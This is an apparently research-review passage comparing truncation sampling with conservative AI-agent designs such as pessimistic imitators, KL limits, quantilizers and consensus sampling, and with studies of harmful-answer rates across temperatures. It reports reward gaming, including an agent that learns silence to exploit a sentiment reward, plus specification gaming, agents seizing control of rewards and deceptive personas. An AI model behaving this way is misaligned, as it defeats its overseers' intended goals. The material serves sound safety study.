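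Because of the bottleneck, the logits of tokens with similar rows in the matrix tend to rise together. After "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gives the fragment "Sw" a probability of 0.22% and the surname "Hanson" 0.17%. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the probability of "Sw" is raised by its similarity to "Swift". Because "Sw" is the more probable of the two, no threshold can remove it and keep "Hanson". Finlayson and colleagues built an experimental sampler that did so by using the matrix to work out which tokens might get their probability from the bottleneck. Raters narrowly preferred its text to that of plain eta-sampling, by 43% to 38%, but the sampler took about a tenth of a second per token.

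*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) finds a different fault in the same layer. The training signal has to pass back through this narrow layer, and in five model families it lost 95–99% of its magnitude there. The paper also shows that the limit on what a model can express is weaker than it seems, since even a hidden state of two numbers can give the most likely token its correct probability. Godey and Artzi also trained models on a made-up language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. With a hidden size of 576, learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabularies it failed at every learning rate they tried. Finlayson and colleagues' sampler assumes that training found the best distribution the model can express, so it probably wouldn't catch errors of this kind.

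### How much human writing is in the tail

If the tail were mostly noise, human writers would rarely use the tokens that truncation removes. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) tested this on fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports by checking, at each position, whether truncation would have kept the word the writer chose. The table gives averages over five open models.

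| Setting | Probability removed | Human tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18% | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8% | 8.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4% | 4.7% |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5% | 5.3% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4% | 4.2% |

The two columns are nearly equal, so writers used the tail about as often as the models predicted. This is evidence against a large smoothing component. If even 1% of every prediction were noise in the tail, a cut that removed 4% of the probability should have removed only about 3% of the human tokens. Most of what these settings remove seems to be ordinary writing, but the tail may well contain nonsense at some steps. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that a match on average doesn't rule out errors in particular contexts.

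Truncation mainly removes words that carry meaning. In three GPT-2 models, top-k with k = 10 removed 42% of the tokens in content words (such as nouns and verbs) and 12% of those in function words (such as "the" and "of"). Hewitt and colleagues had warned that truncation could make models unable to discuss topics and names that are already rare.

### Newer rules for where to cut

About a dozen truncation rules are now in use, and most of the recent ones adapt the cutoff to the shape of the distribution. Min-p scales the cutoff with the probability of the top token. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced top-nσ, which keeps every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest one, with n = 1 as the default. Temperature divides the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same number, so top-nσ allows the same tokens at any temperature. By contrast, when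 Tang, Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for a random digit at a temperature of 1.5, min-p let in "123".

P-less sampling, from Tan and colleagues, has nothing to tune. Its cutoff is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. The top token always passes, so the allowed set is never empty. For the five-token example, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, the rules disagree widely:

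| Rule | Cutoff | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 0.0009 | A to E |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 0.05 | A to C |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | about 0.12 | A to C |
| P-less | 0.364 | A |

Zhou and colleagues compared several truncation rules, though not min-p, by "risk", which they define as the number of surplus tokens in the allowed set, relative to the smallest set that covers every continuation found in their tree of Wikipedia sentences. This risk is the danger of incoherent text, not of harm. At an average risk of 1, nucleus sampling covered only 15–19% of the smallest covering set, while adaptive sampling, the best performer, covered 25–27%.

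It is unclear how much the choice of rule matters. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the advantage first reported for min-p came from a comparison that tried more than twice as many settings for min-p as for nucleus sampling. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, ran pairs of rules on the same random draws, so that both produced the same text until a draw fell between their cutoffs. On grade-school mathematics problems, min-p at 0.05 and nucleus sampling at 0.95 had produced different text in 73% of answers by the 256th token. Yet in all eight pairs of settings they tested for accuracy, the scores differed by less than 2.4 percentage points. They estimate that detecting a one-point difference would take roughly 15,000 to 24,000 prompts, using ordinary paired tests and one answer per prompt.

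Khanbayov and Kurban also point out that nearly all these rules sort the tokens by probability and keep the top of the list, differing only in where the list ends. Any such rule that keeps a harmless token therefore also keeps every harmful token ranked above it. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues exclude bad tokens above the cutoff from their measure, calling such errors "unsolvable by truncation".

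A better estimate of the support can be worse for safety. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 removes the rare compliant opening in the earlier example, which has a probability of 0.001. Eta-sampling with ε = 0.0009 keeps it, because eta-sampling is designed to keep tokens like this one that nucleus sampling discards. P-less sampling removes it, but does badly when the probability of refusing is spread over many openings. In the earlier example with thirty refusal openings, its cutoff is 0.137, so it discards all thirty and the model always complies.

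### From plausible to safe

Even a cutoff that removed exactly the tokens outside the true support would leave a distribution of human writing. Finlayson and colleagues use internet text as a stand-in for that distribution, and the internet contains threats, scams and dangerous medical advice. If people continue a certain text in a harmful way 2% of the time, a model with λ = 0.8 does so about 1.6% of the time, because the other 20% of its probability comes from smoothing. Perfect desmoothing brings the rate back up to 2%. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the training data in their ethics statement, where they write that "the training distribution must then be chosen with care".

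Training data contains falsehoods too, and tighter truncation doesn't reliably keep them out of a model's output. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat false things that people say. It scored 42.1% with no truncation, 33.8% with greedy decoding, and between 35.5% and 38.9% with nucleus sampling. Top-k sampling gave the best result, 43.6%. This is a single small model from 2019, but it makes sense that truncation can lower the score, since a common misconception can be the most likely continuation.

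Plausible pieces can also add up to a text that nobody would write. Without smoothing, every run of five words from Hewitt and colleagues' 5-gram model comes from real text, yet one sample begins with the sensors on a drone's flight controller and ends with "everyone involved lived to sing another day". A neural network takes much more of the preceding text into account, which makes such drift rarer. If every token is possible given everything before it, the whole text is possible too, so in theory the network can't leave the support at all. But this is a weak standard, because possible texts include a leaflet that gives the dose of one medicine under the name of another. Such a leaflet consists entirely of ordinary phrases, and the wrong number only needs to be likely enough to pass the cutoff at the step where the dose is chosen.

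The theory also fits base models best. Safety tuning rewards the answers that developers prefer, which are not a sample of what people write, so it is unclear what the "true distribution" would be or what it would mean for truncation to recover it.

Finally, the guarantee covers one step at a time and takes the preceding text as given. It requires δ to be small in the current context, which we can reasonably hope for only when that context resembles the training text. Hewitt notes in his plain-language explanation of the 5-gram example that once the text contains a sequence the model has never seen, the model's probabilities for the next word are undefined. A neural network always produces some distribution, and after a strange enough prompt it may put 0.99 on a token no writer would choose. Every rule described here would keep that token. An imitator that can ask its demonstrator for help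 could stop at that point, but a sampler has to pick a token.

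## How does truncation compare with agents designed to be conservative?

Truncation and conservative agents both rule out options that look too unlikely. Truncation gives the removed probability to the remaining tokens, so the model always writes something, while the most cautious agents use that probability to ask for help or give no answer. Other designs let an agent pursue a goal but limit how far it can depart from a trusted source of behaviour, and some of those limits stay the same however long the output is.

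### Imitators that ask for help

An imitator learns to act as a demonstrator would, the demonstrator being a trusted person or program. In bounded-support imitation, the imitator takes an action only if the demonstrator might take it too. With h standing for everything that has happened so far, the rule is

if imitator(a | h) > 0, then demonstrator(a | h) > 0

Truncation aims for something similar when it tries to keep only the tokens a human writer might use, but it works from a single set of probabilities. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a pessimistic imitator that compares many possible models of the demonstrator. At each step it does the following:

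1. It weights the models by Bayes' rule, so a model that has predicted the demonstrator's past actions well counts for more.
2. It ranks the models and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The designer chooses α, a small number.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

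Suppose three models with equal weight survive the second step:

| | a | b | c | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | |
| Model 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average of the models | 0.55 | 0.433 | 0.017 | |
| Nucleus sampling on the average, p = 0.9 | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0 | 0 |

The imitator never takes c on its own, because two of the models rule it out, and it asks the demonstrator one time in ten. Nucleus sampling also drops c, but it rescales the probabilities of a and b to sum to one and never involves the demonstrator.

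The two methods can also drop different actions. Suppose one model gives actions a, b and c probabilities of 0.92, 0.08 and 0, and a second model with the same weight gives them 0, 0.08 and 0.92. The averages are 0.46, 0.08 and 0.46. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps a and c, each of which has zero probability under one of the models, and drops b, the only action with positive probability under both. The imitator takes b 8% of the time and asks for help the other 92% of the time.

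If both models had given 0.46, 0.08 and 0.46, the average would have been the same, but the imitator would never have asked, because both models would have predicted the same variation between a and c in the demonstrator's choices. A single next-token distribution is identical in the two cases, so a truncation rule that uses only that distribution can't distinguish an unpredictable demonstrator from one the model has learned little about.

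### The guarantee and its price

Suppose the kept models always include an exact model of the demonstrator. The lowest probability that any of them gives an action can't be higher than the exact model's, so the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Because this holds at every step, a text of any length that the imitator writes without asking is no more probable than it would be from the demonstrator.

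Truncation gives the missing probability to the remaining tokens, so nucleus sampling at 0.9 can make a 100-token answer up to 38,000 times as likely. A pessimistic imitator instead uses the missing probability as its chance of asking the demonstrator for help. If 10% is missing at each of 100 steps, it finishes without asking only about once in 38,000 tries. Few demonstrators would tolerate about ten questions for every 100 tokens, so the design seems better suited to larger actions than single tokens.

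Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the exact model stays among the kept ones forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight it had at the start. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9%. They also prove that questions become rare. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

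(number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

This allows infinitely many questions as long as they become less frequent. If θ fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, for example, there would be about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

In practice the imitator can ask far less often than the formula's limit suggests. In a toy example by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, it recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. It chooses four yes-or-no features for each recommendation, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client quits once the evidence shows that the choices don't follow the pattern the client wants. The imitator started with about half a million models of the demonstrator and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times on average, and no client ever quit. The formula's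 limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight.

Another of their theorems sets an upper limit on the probability of a bad event when the imitator is in charge, based on its probability when the demonstrator is in charge. The limit approaches zero as the demonstrator's probability does, but very slowly. With the toy example's numbers, the limit is above 1, and therefore useless, unless the demonstrator's probability is below about e to the power of −6 × 10¹⁹.

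All of this requires one of the models to be exactly right, including in situations nobody has seen yet. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is infeasible in many settings. α should also be a few orders of magnitude below w, but w is unknown, so they can't offer general guidance on setting α. The imitator also copies the demonstrator's faults. If every model predicts that the demonstrator will do something harmful one time in a thousand, the imitator will do it too, whereas nucleus sampling might well remove it.

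### Staying close to a learned imitator

A faithful imitator does no better than its demonstrator. Developers who want more can train an agent to earn rewards while limiting how far it departs from an imitator. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(agent ‖ imitator) = Σ agent(y) × log(agent(y) / imitator(y)), summed over all possible outputs y

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If an agent gives only outputs from a set that the imitator would produce once in N tries, and keeps their relative odds the same, its divergence from the imitator is log N. A divergence of ten nats corresponds to an N of about 22,026.

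Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show why an agent can stay close to a learned imitator without staying close to the demonstrator. Training on the demonstrator's actions makes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small, and the developers' limit makes KL(agent ‖ imitator) small, but neither limits KL(agent ‖ demonstrator). Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action, while the imitator and the agent both take it 0.5% of the time. Then KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) is 0.005 nats and KL(agent ‖ imitator) is zero, but KL(agent ‖ demonstrator) is infinite.

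Their main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the demonstrator and initially gives more weight to models with shorter programs. For any of these models and any event E that has never happened, a second model behaves exactly like the first until E happens and pursues the reward from then on. The second model's program needs Δ more bits, mainly to describe E, the reward and the search for a good strategy, so its starting weight is at least 2 to the power of −Δ times the first one's. Because E has never happened, both models have made the same predictions, and past data cannot separate them.

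When E happens, the imitator still assigns a probability of roughly 2 to the power of −Δ to pursuing the reward. An agent that switches to this behaviour uses at most about Δ bits of divergence in total, however long it continues. If Δ were 20 bits, a divergence budget of 14 nats for the agent's whole lifetime would cover the switch.

More training data barely helps. Once the simple events have happened, E has to be more complicated, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

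The theorem is alarming only if the strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward are bad. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues assume they often are, since an agent might get the most reward by taking control of the reward itself. Because no computer can run the theorem's idealised imitator, they looked for the same effect in a real language model.

The experiment used a written conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, an open base model, wrote the student's lines, and the agent wrote the teacher's. For each student reply, the agent earned a reward from 0 to 1, equal to a separate program's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent's design prevented it from exceeding a fixed KL budget per conversation. There were three runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, one of which the researchers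 discarded because the agent had learned too little.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. The first few silences used most of the budget. By then silence was the established pattern, so Mixtral gave it a high probability and continuing it used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't be silent every time, but it used nearly its whole budget to make silence more likely.

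GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of conversations without the benefit of the reward. It usually preferred the agent with less freedom to pursue it:

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

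When the conversation was longer but the total divergence budget stayed the same, empty lines were about as frequent as in the shorter conversation with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

They also argue that the agent's behaviour had moved further from that of the people in Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral's own, because they think it implausible that even one in 22,000 such conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. This is a guess about the data, not a measurement. The experiment didn't test the claim that reward-seeking strategies have short programs, because silence would be a simple behaviour under any reward. But it shows that an agent can use a modest budget to push a base model into a simple pattern and keep it there.

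Truncating the imitator first would probably not prevent this. Truncation would set some of the imitator's probabilities to zero, and an agent with a finite KL budget can't do anything to which the imitator gives zero probability. This might rule out the first silence. But after a few silences, or a prompt that already contains some, another silence is among the most probable continuations, so every truncation rule would keep it.

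### Pessimism as a remedy

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator as the reference point. Its probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's as long as the exact model is among those it keeps. Every ratio in the KL formula is then at least as large as it would be with the demonstrator in the imitator's place, so

KL(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ demonstrator)

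An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator. It also can't take an action that any of the kept models rules out, because the divergence would then be infinite. In their words, the principle changes from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

Being conservative means the agent sometimes can't act. In the three-model example, the pessimistic imitator's probabilities add up to 0.9, so an agent that always acts must use at least log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, of its budget at each such step. A budget of 10 nats runs out after about 95 steps. If the models disagree so much that every action gets probability zero, no finite budget is enough, and the agent has to leave the choice to the demonstrator.

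Cohen, Bengio and colleagues couldn't test the remedy because nobody knew how to compute a practical version when they wrote. A group of separately trained networks might stand in for the kept models. The researchers are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. They also expect the limit to reduce performance somewhat, since it rules out strategies that no human would think of.

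A more recent method compares whole answers. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with k models, of which they assume that at least s are safe, without knowing which. Their program draws an answer from a randomly chosen model. It then accepts the answer with a probability equal to

(average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it) / (average of all k)

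An answer to which only one model gives a high probability rarely passes. After R rejections, the program gives no answer. The probability of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models, regardless of the answer's length. In the three-model example with s = 2, the program never returns c. It gives no answer 5% of the time with R = 1 and 0.25% of the time with R = 2.

Kalai and colleagues tested this on images, using three sources and 30 prompts. One source hid a made-up credit card number in its pictures, so choosing a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned an unsafe picture. It gave no picture for 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and always gave one with R = 4. This was an easy test, because both safe sources were the same image model and agreed perfectly. They warn that separately trained language models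 may overlap very little on long texts, in which case consensus sampling would almost always abstain. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by identifying models that seem unsafe on a given task and leaving them out.

### Quantilizers

A KL limit restricts an average, so it can allow one rare output to become much more common. Suppose an agent raises an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and shrinks all other probabilities in proportion. The output is now 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that a KL limit can fail to secure good outcomes when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows.

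A quantilizer restricts the largest increase instead. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, which might reflect how likely a human is to take each one. It sorts the actions by how useful they seem and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution:

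quantilizer(a) ≤ base(a) / q

If harm can't be negative, multiplying both sides by each action's harm and adding up over all actions shows that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most 10 times as harmful on average, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the one that seems most useful would be a disaster. An agent that always takes the plan that seems most useful will cause the disaster every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 plans, so the probability of disaster is 1%, ten times the base rate of 0.1%. Taylor also proved that no other strategy achieves more apparent usefulness with the same guarantee, because a quantilizer gives the actions that seem most useful as much probability as the limit allows and gives the others none.

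Nucleus sampling is almost a quantilizer for single tokens. Its base is the next-token distribution, its q is p, and it ranks tokens by their probability instead of their usefulness. (The two treat the last token to make the cut slightly differently.) But nucleus sampling selects again at every token, so the limit on how much it can raise an answer's probability grows with the answer's length. A quantilizer that chooses among whole answers selects only once, so with q = 0.1 it can make an answer at most 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, whether the answer has 20 tokens or 20,000.

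Quantilizers lose this advantage when they choose repeatedly. Six separate choices with q = 0.1 could make a certain sequence of actions a million times as likely, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to multi-step decisions by choosing a whole policy, and gives an efficient algorithm for problems small enough to list every state.

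Best-of-N sampling is a simple way to get a similar guarantee from a language model. It draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if it is drawn, so it becomes at most N times as likely as in a single draw. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that this strategy is vulnerable when the scores are accurate only for typical answers. It proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual answers, which applies pessimism to the reward instead of the probabilities.

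Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the stated goal was a poor stand-in for the real one. In one task, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward without falling, but it earned rewards for leaning forward. Agents that maximised the stated goal exploited it in all three tasks, and the robot leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations scored better on the real goal than those agents every time, but they rarely beat plain imitation. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 beat it by a wide margin, on the hopping task. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, a car between two hills and a pinball game.

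Carey also found that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how much the stated goal can underrate an action, though it may overrate one by any amount. If errors can be unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Quantilizers did best at hopping, even though pinball was the task that best met the condition. Carey suggests that extra error may have come from giving the quantilizers only a sample of the base distribution and from training them approximately.

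### Must the base distribution already be safe?

A quantilizer can multiply the risk of harm in its base distribution by up to 1/q. If the base distribution causes harm once in a million times, q = 0.1 allows harm at most once in 100,000. If it causes harm 2% of the time, as ordinary internet text might after some prompts, the limit is 20%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose the acceptable level of risk. It also warns that lowering q may seem to keep improving performance until the quantilizer suddenly fails.

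The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* takes the objection further. The natural base is a language model prompted with a description of a good and capable person. But the model might write as someone who only believes they are good, and strict selection might favour a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant scientist. The post concludes that a quantilizer becomes more capable than its base only by becoming more dangerous, and that the gain requires a lot of computation. Keeping the best of 1,024 answers takes 1,024 times as much computation as drawing one, and narrows the choice by only ten bits.

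One commenter on the post replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that simply maximise a goal, when the base is safe and mild selection is enough, and were never meant to make language models safer. The commenter thinks the real weakness is that the training data may not be safe to begin with. Another defence, in a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, is that people can sometimes specify a policy they know to be safe even though they can't say how much harm other actions would do. Taylor's theorem shows that they can't do better than a quantilizer then.

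A middle position is that the base distribution contains some bad actions, but they are rare. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is very likely fine. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same reasoning to false rewards. Its agent explores, lists the states where the observed reward is above a threshold, and picks one at random. This works if genuine high rewards greatly outnumber false ones.

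These replies narrow the objection but don't remove it. Quantilizers remain useful where harm is very rare in the base distribution and the task needs an answer only slightly better than typical. Truncation depends on its base model in much the same way, but it has no measure of usefulness to justify the extra risk.

### Support constraints in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's actions and can't try any of its own. It estimates the long-term value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Those estimates can be very wrong for actions that don't appear in the record, so the agent tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named this problem extrapolation error and proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ),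 which considers only actions that resemble those in the record.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted BCQ to tasks with a fixed list of possible actions. A network first learns to imitate the record. The agent then keeps every action that satisfies

imitator(a) / imitator(most likely action) > τ

which is the same cutoff as in min-p sampling, with τ in place of b. In the five-token example, τ = 0.1 would keep A, B and C. Among these the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, which could well be C. With τ = 0 there is no constraint, and τ = 1 gives plain imitation.

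Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on Atari games, using ten million recorded steps from a half-trained player that sometimes acted at random. Many of the standard methods did worse than that player. BCQ did better than all the other methods and at least matched how well the player did when its random moves were removed.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, described a method called BEAR. In its theoretical form, BEAR gives an action zero probability if the recorded player took it with a probability below a fixed threshold ε, just as epsilon sampling does with tokens. They prove that ε controls a trade-off. A high threshold keeps the agent where its value estimates are reliable but may exclude the best actions. In practice the recorded player's probabilities are unknown, so BEAR approximates the constraint by comparing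 samples of actions.

Kumar and colleagues argue that an agent should be limited to actions the player took, which is called a support constraint, but should not have to copy how often the player took them. If the player acted almost at random, an agent that stayed close to those frequencies would too. An agent with only a support constraint can choose the best of the player's actions every time.

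The conservative agent's cutoff removes actions it has too little data on. Its value estimates then have to steer it away from common actions that turn out badly, so the agent is safe only if those estimates account for the harm. Truncating a language model's distribution applies only a cutoff, so a common but harmful continuation stays common.

### Limits, assumptions and uncertainty

The methods compare as follows:

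| Method | What it bounds | What it assumes | What it does when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | An n-token answer becomes at most p⁻ⁿ times as likely | Harmful tokens are among the unlikely ones | Picks one of the remaining tokens |
| Pessimistic imitator | Its own actions are never more likely than the demonstrator's | One of its models is exactly right, and α is small enough | Asks the demonstrator |
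| KL limit to a learned imitator | The average log-ratio to the imitator | The imitator rules out what the demonstrator would never do | Acts, guided by the reward |
| KL limit to a pessimistic imitator | The average log-ratio to the demonstrator | The same as the pessimistic imitator | Asks or doesn't act |
| Consensus sampling | Risk is at most R times the average of the s safest models | At least s models are safe, and they overlap enough to give answers | Gives no answer |
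| Quantilizer | Expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's | Harm is very rare in the base distribution | Picks at random from the top fraction q |
| BCQ and BEAR | Actions that are rare in the record are excluded, approximately in practice | The record contains good actions, and the reward accounts for harm | Picks the allowed action with the best estimate |

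## Do tighter settings lower the average rate of harmful answers?

At temperatures between 0 and 1, tighter settings do little to lower the average rate at which safety-tuned models answer plain harmful requests. They usually change the rate by a few percentage points at most, and sometimes raise it. The choice of truncation rule seems to matter even less. Temperatures well above 1 tend to raise the rate until the text becomes incoherent. Temperature has a clearer effect on consistency. As it rises, a model more often refuses a request on one try and answers it on the next.

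The evidence comes mainly from sweeps, in which researchers give a model the same harmful requests under several decoding settings. A judge, usually another language model, labels each answer as harmful or not. If the model answers each request once, the share labelled harmful is an estimate of the average query risk over those requests.

### A sweep of one model

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT at a range of sampling settings. This Olmo 3 model had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences or by reinforcement learning. They used 436 requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request, and 1,200 from another benchmark, AILuminate. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer gave substantive help. For comparison, they also scored the SORRY-Bench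 answers with that benchmark's own judge and the AILuminate answers with Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 2.

| Temperature | Truncation | SORRY-Bench, Haiku | AILuminate, Haiku | SORRY-Bench, own judge | AILuminate, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 14.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 3.7% | 5.4% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.7 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 12.2% | 1.4% |
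| 1.0 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 3.4% | 6.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| 1.3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8.3% | 14.1% | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| 1.6 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 5.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| 1.0 | Top-k, k = 50 | 4.1% | 6.4% | 16.3% | 1.3% |
| 1.0 | Min-p, b = 0.1 | 3.0% | 6.4% | 13.0% | 1.9% |

Up to T = 1.0, the differences in Haiku's labels are tiny. On SORRY-Bench, 3.0% is 13 answers and 4.1% is 18. Latif and colleagues happened to run the model twice under greedy decoding, and got 3.9% and then 3.0%. That gap is as large as any between the nucleus settings from T = 0 to T = 1.0.

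Only 63% of the SORRY-Bench answers were identical in the two runs, although greedy decoding should in theory give the same answer every time. The cause is probably rounding, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the logits slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

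So the sweep shows no sign that lowering the temperature from T = 1.0 to T = 0 made the model safer, or that nucleus sampling, top-k and min-p differ in safety. It can't show whether truncation helps at all, because every run at T = 1.0 used some form of it, with no pure sampling run for comparison.

At T = 1.3, the share of answers that Haiku rated harmful rose to 8.3% on SORRY-Bench and 14.1% on AILuminate, even with nucleus sampling set to 0.9.

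### Refusals that flip

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, with no truncation, for a total of 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows how many requests "flipped", meaning their five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label.

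| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1.0, but full compliance was lowest at T = 1.0, at 3.0%. An operator trying to minimize flips would therefore choose a lower temperature than one trying to minimize full compliance.

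Many of the flips were between a refusal and partial help. Across all twenty runs per model, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once. That share falls to 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance. The flips were also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By this standard, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Models seem least consistent when it is debatable whether they should refuse.

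Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found a similar pattern in nine tuned models from six families. They collected about 322,000 answers at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and used six judge models to label them. In vulnerable models, their measure of flipped decisions reached 53.0% at T = 1.0, even where the average rate of harmful answers changed only modestly. They also varied quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. For seven of the nine models, the lowest precision left the harmful rate unchanged or reduced it, and its effects did not systematically compound with those of temperature.

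In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used repeated answers to estimate the query risk of each of 100 malicious instructions. The average risk stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the individual risks became much more spread out as temperature rose. Under greedy decoding, each request has a risk of either 0 or 100%, apart from rounding effects, while at higher temperatures more requests fall in between.

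Truncation doesn't stop the label for the same request from changing between runs. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) ran two small models twice at a temperature of 0.7 with p = 0.8 and k = 20, which are fairly tight settings. The label differed between runs on 15.1% of 562 requests for one model and 18.9% for the other. The test deliberately made refusing difficult, so labels would probably change less often on ordinary requests.

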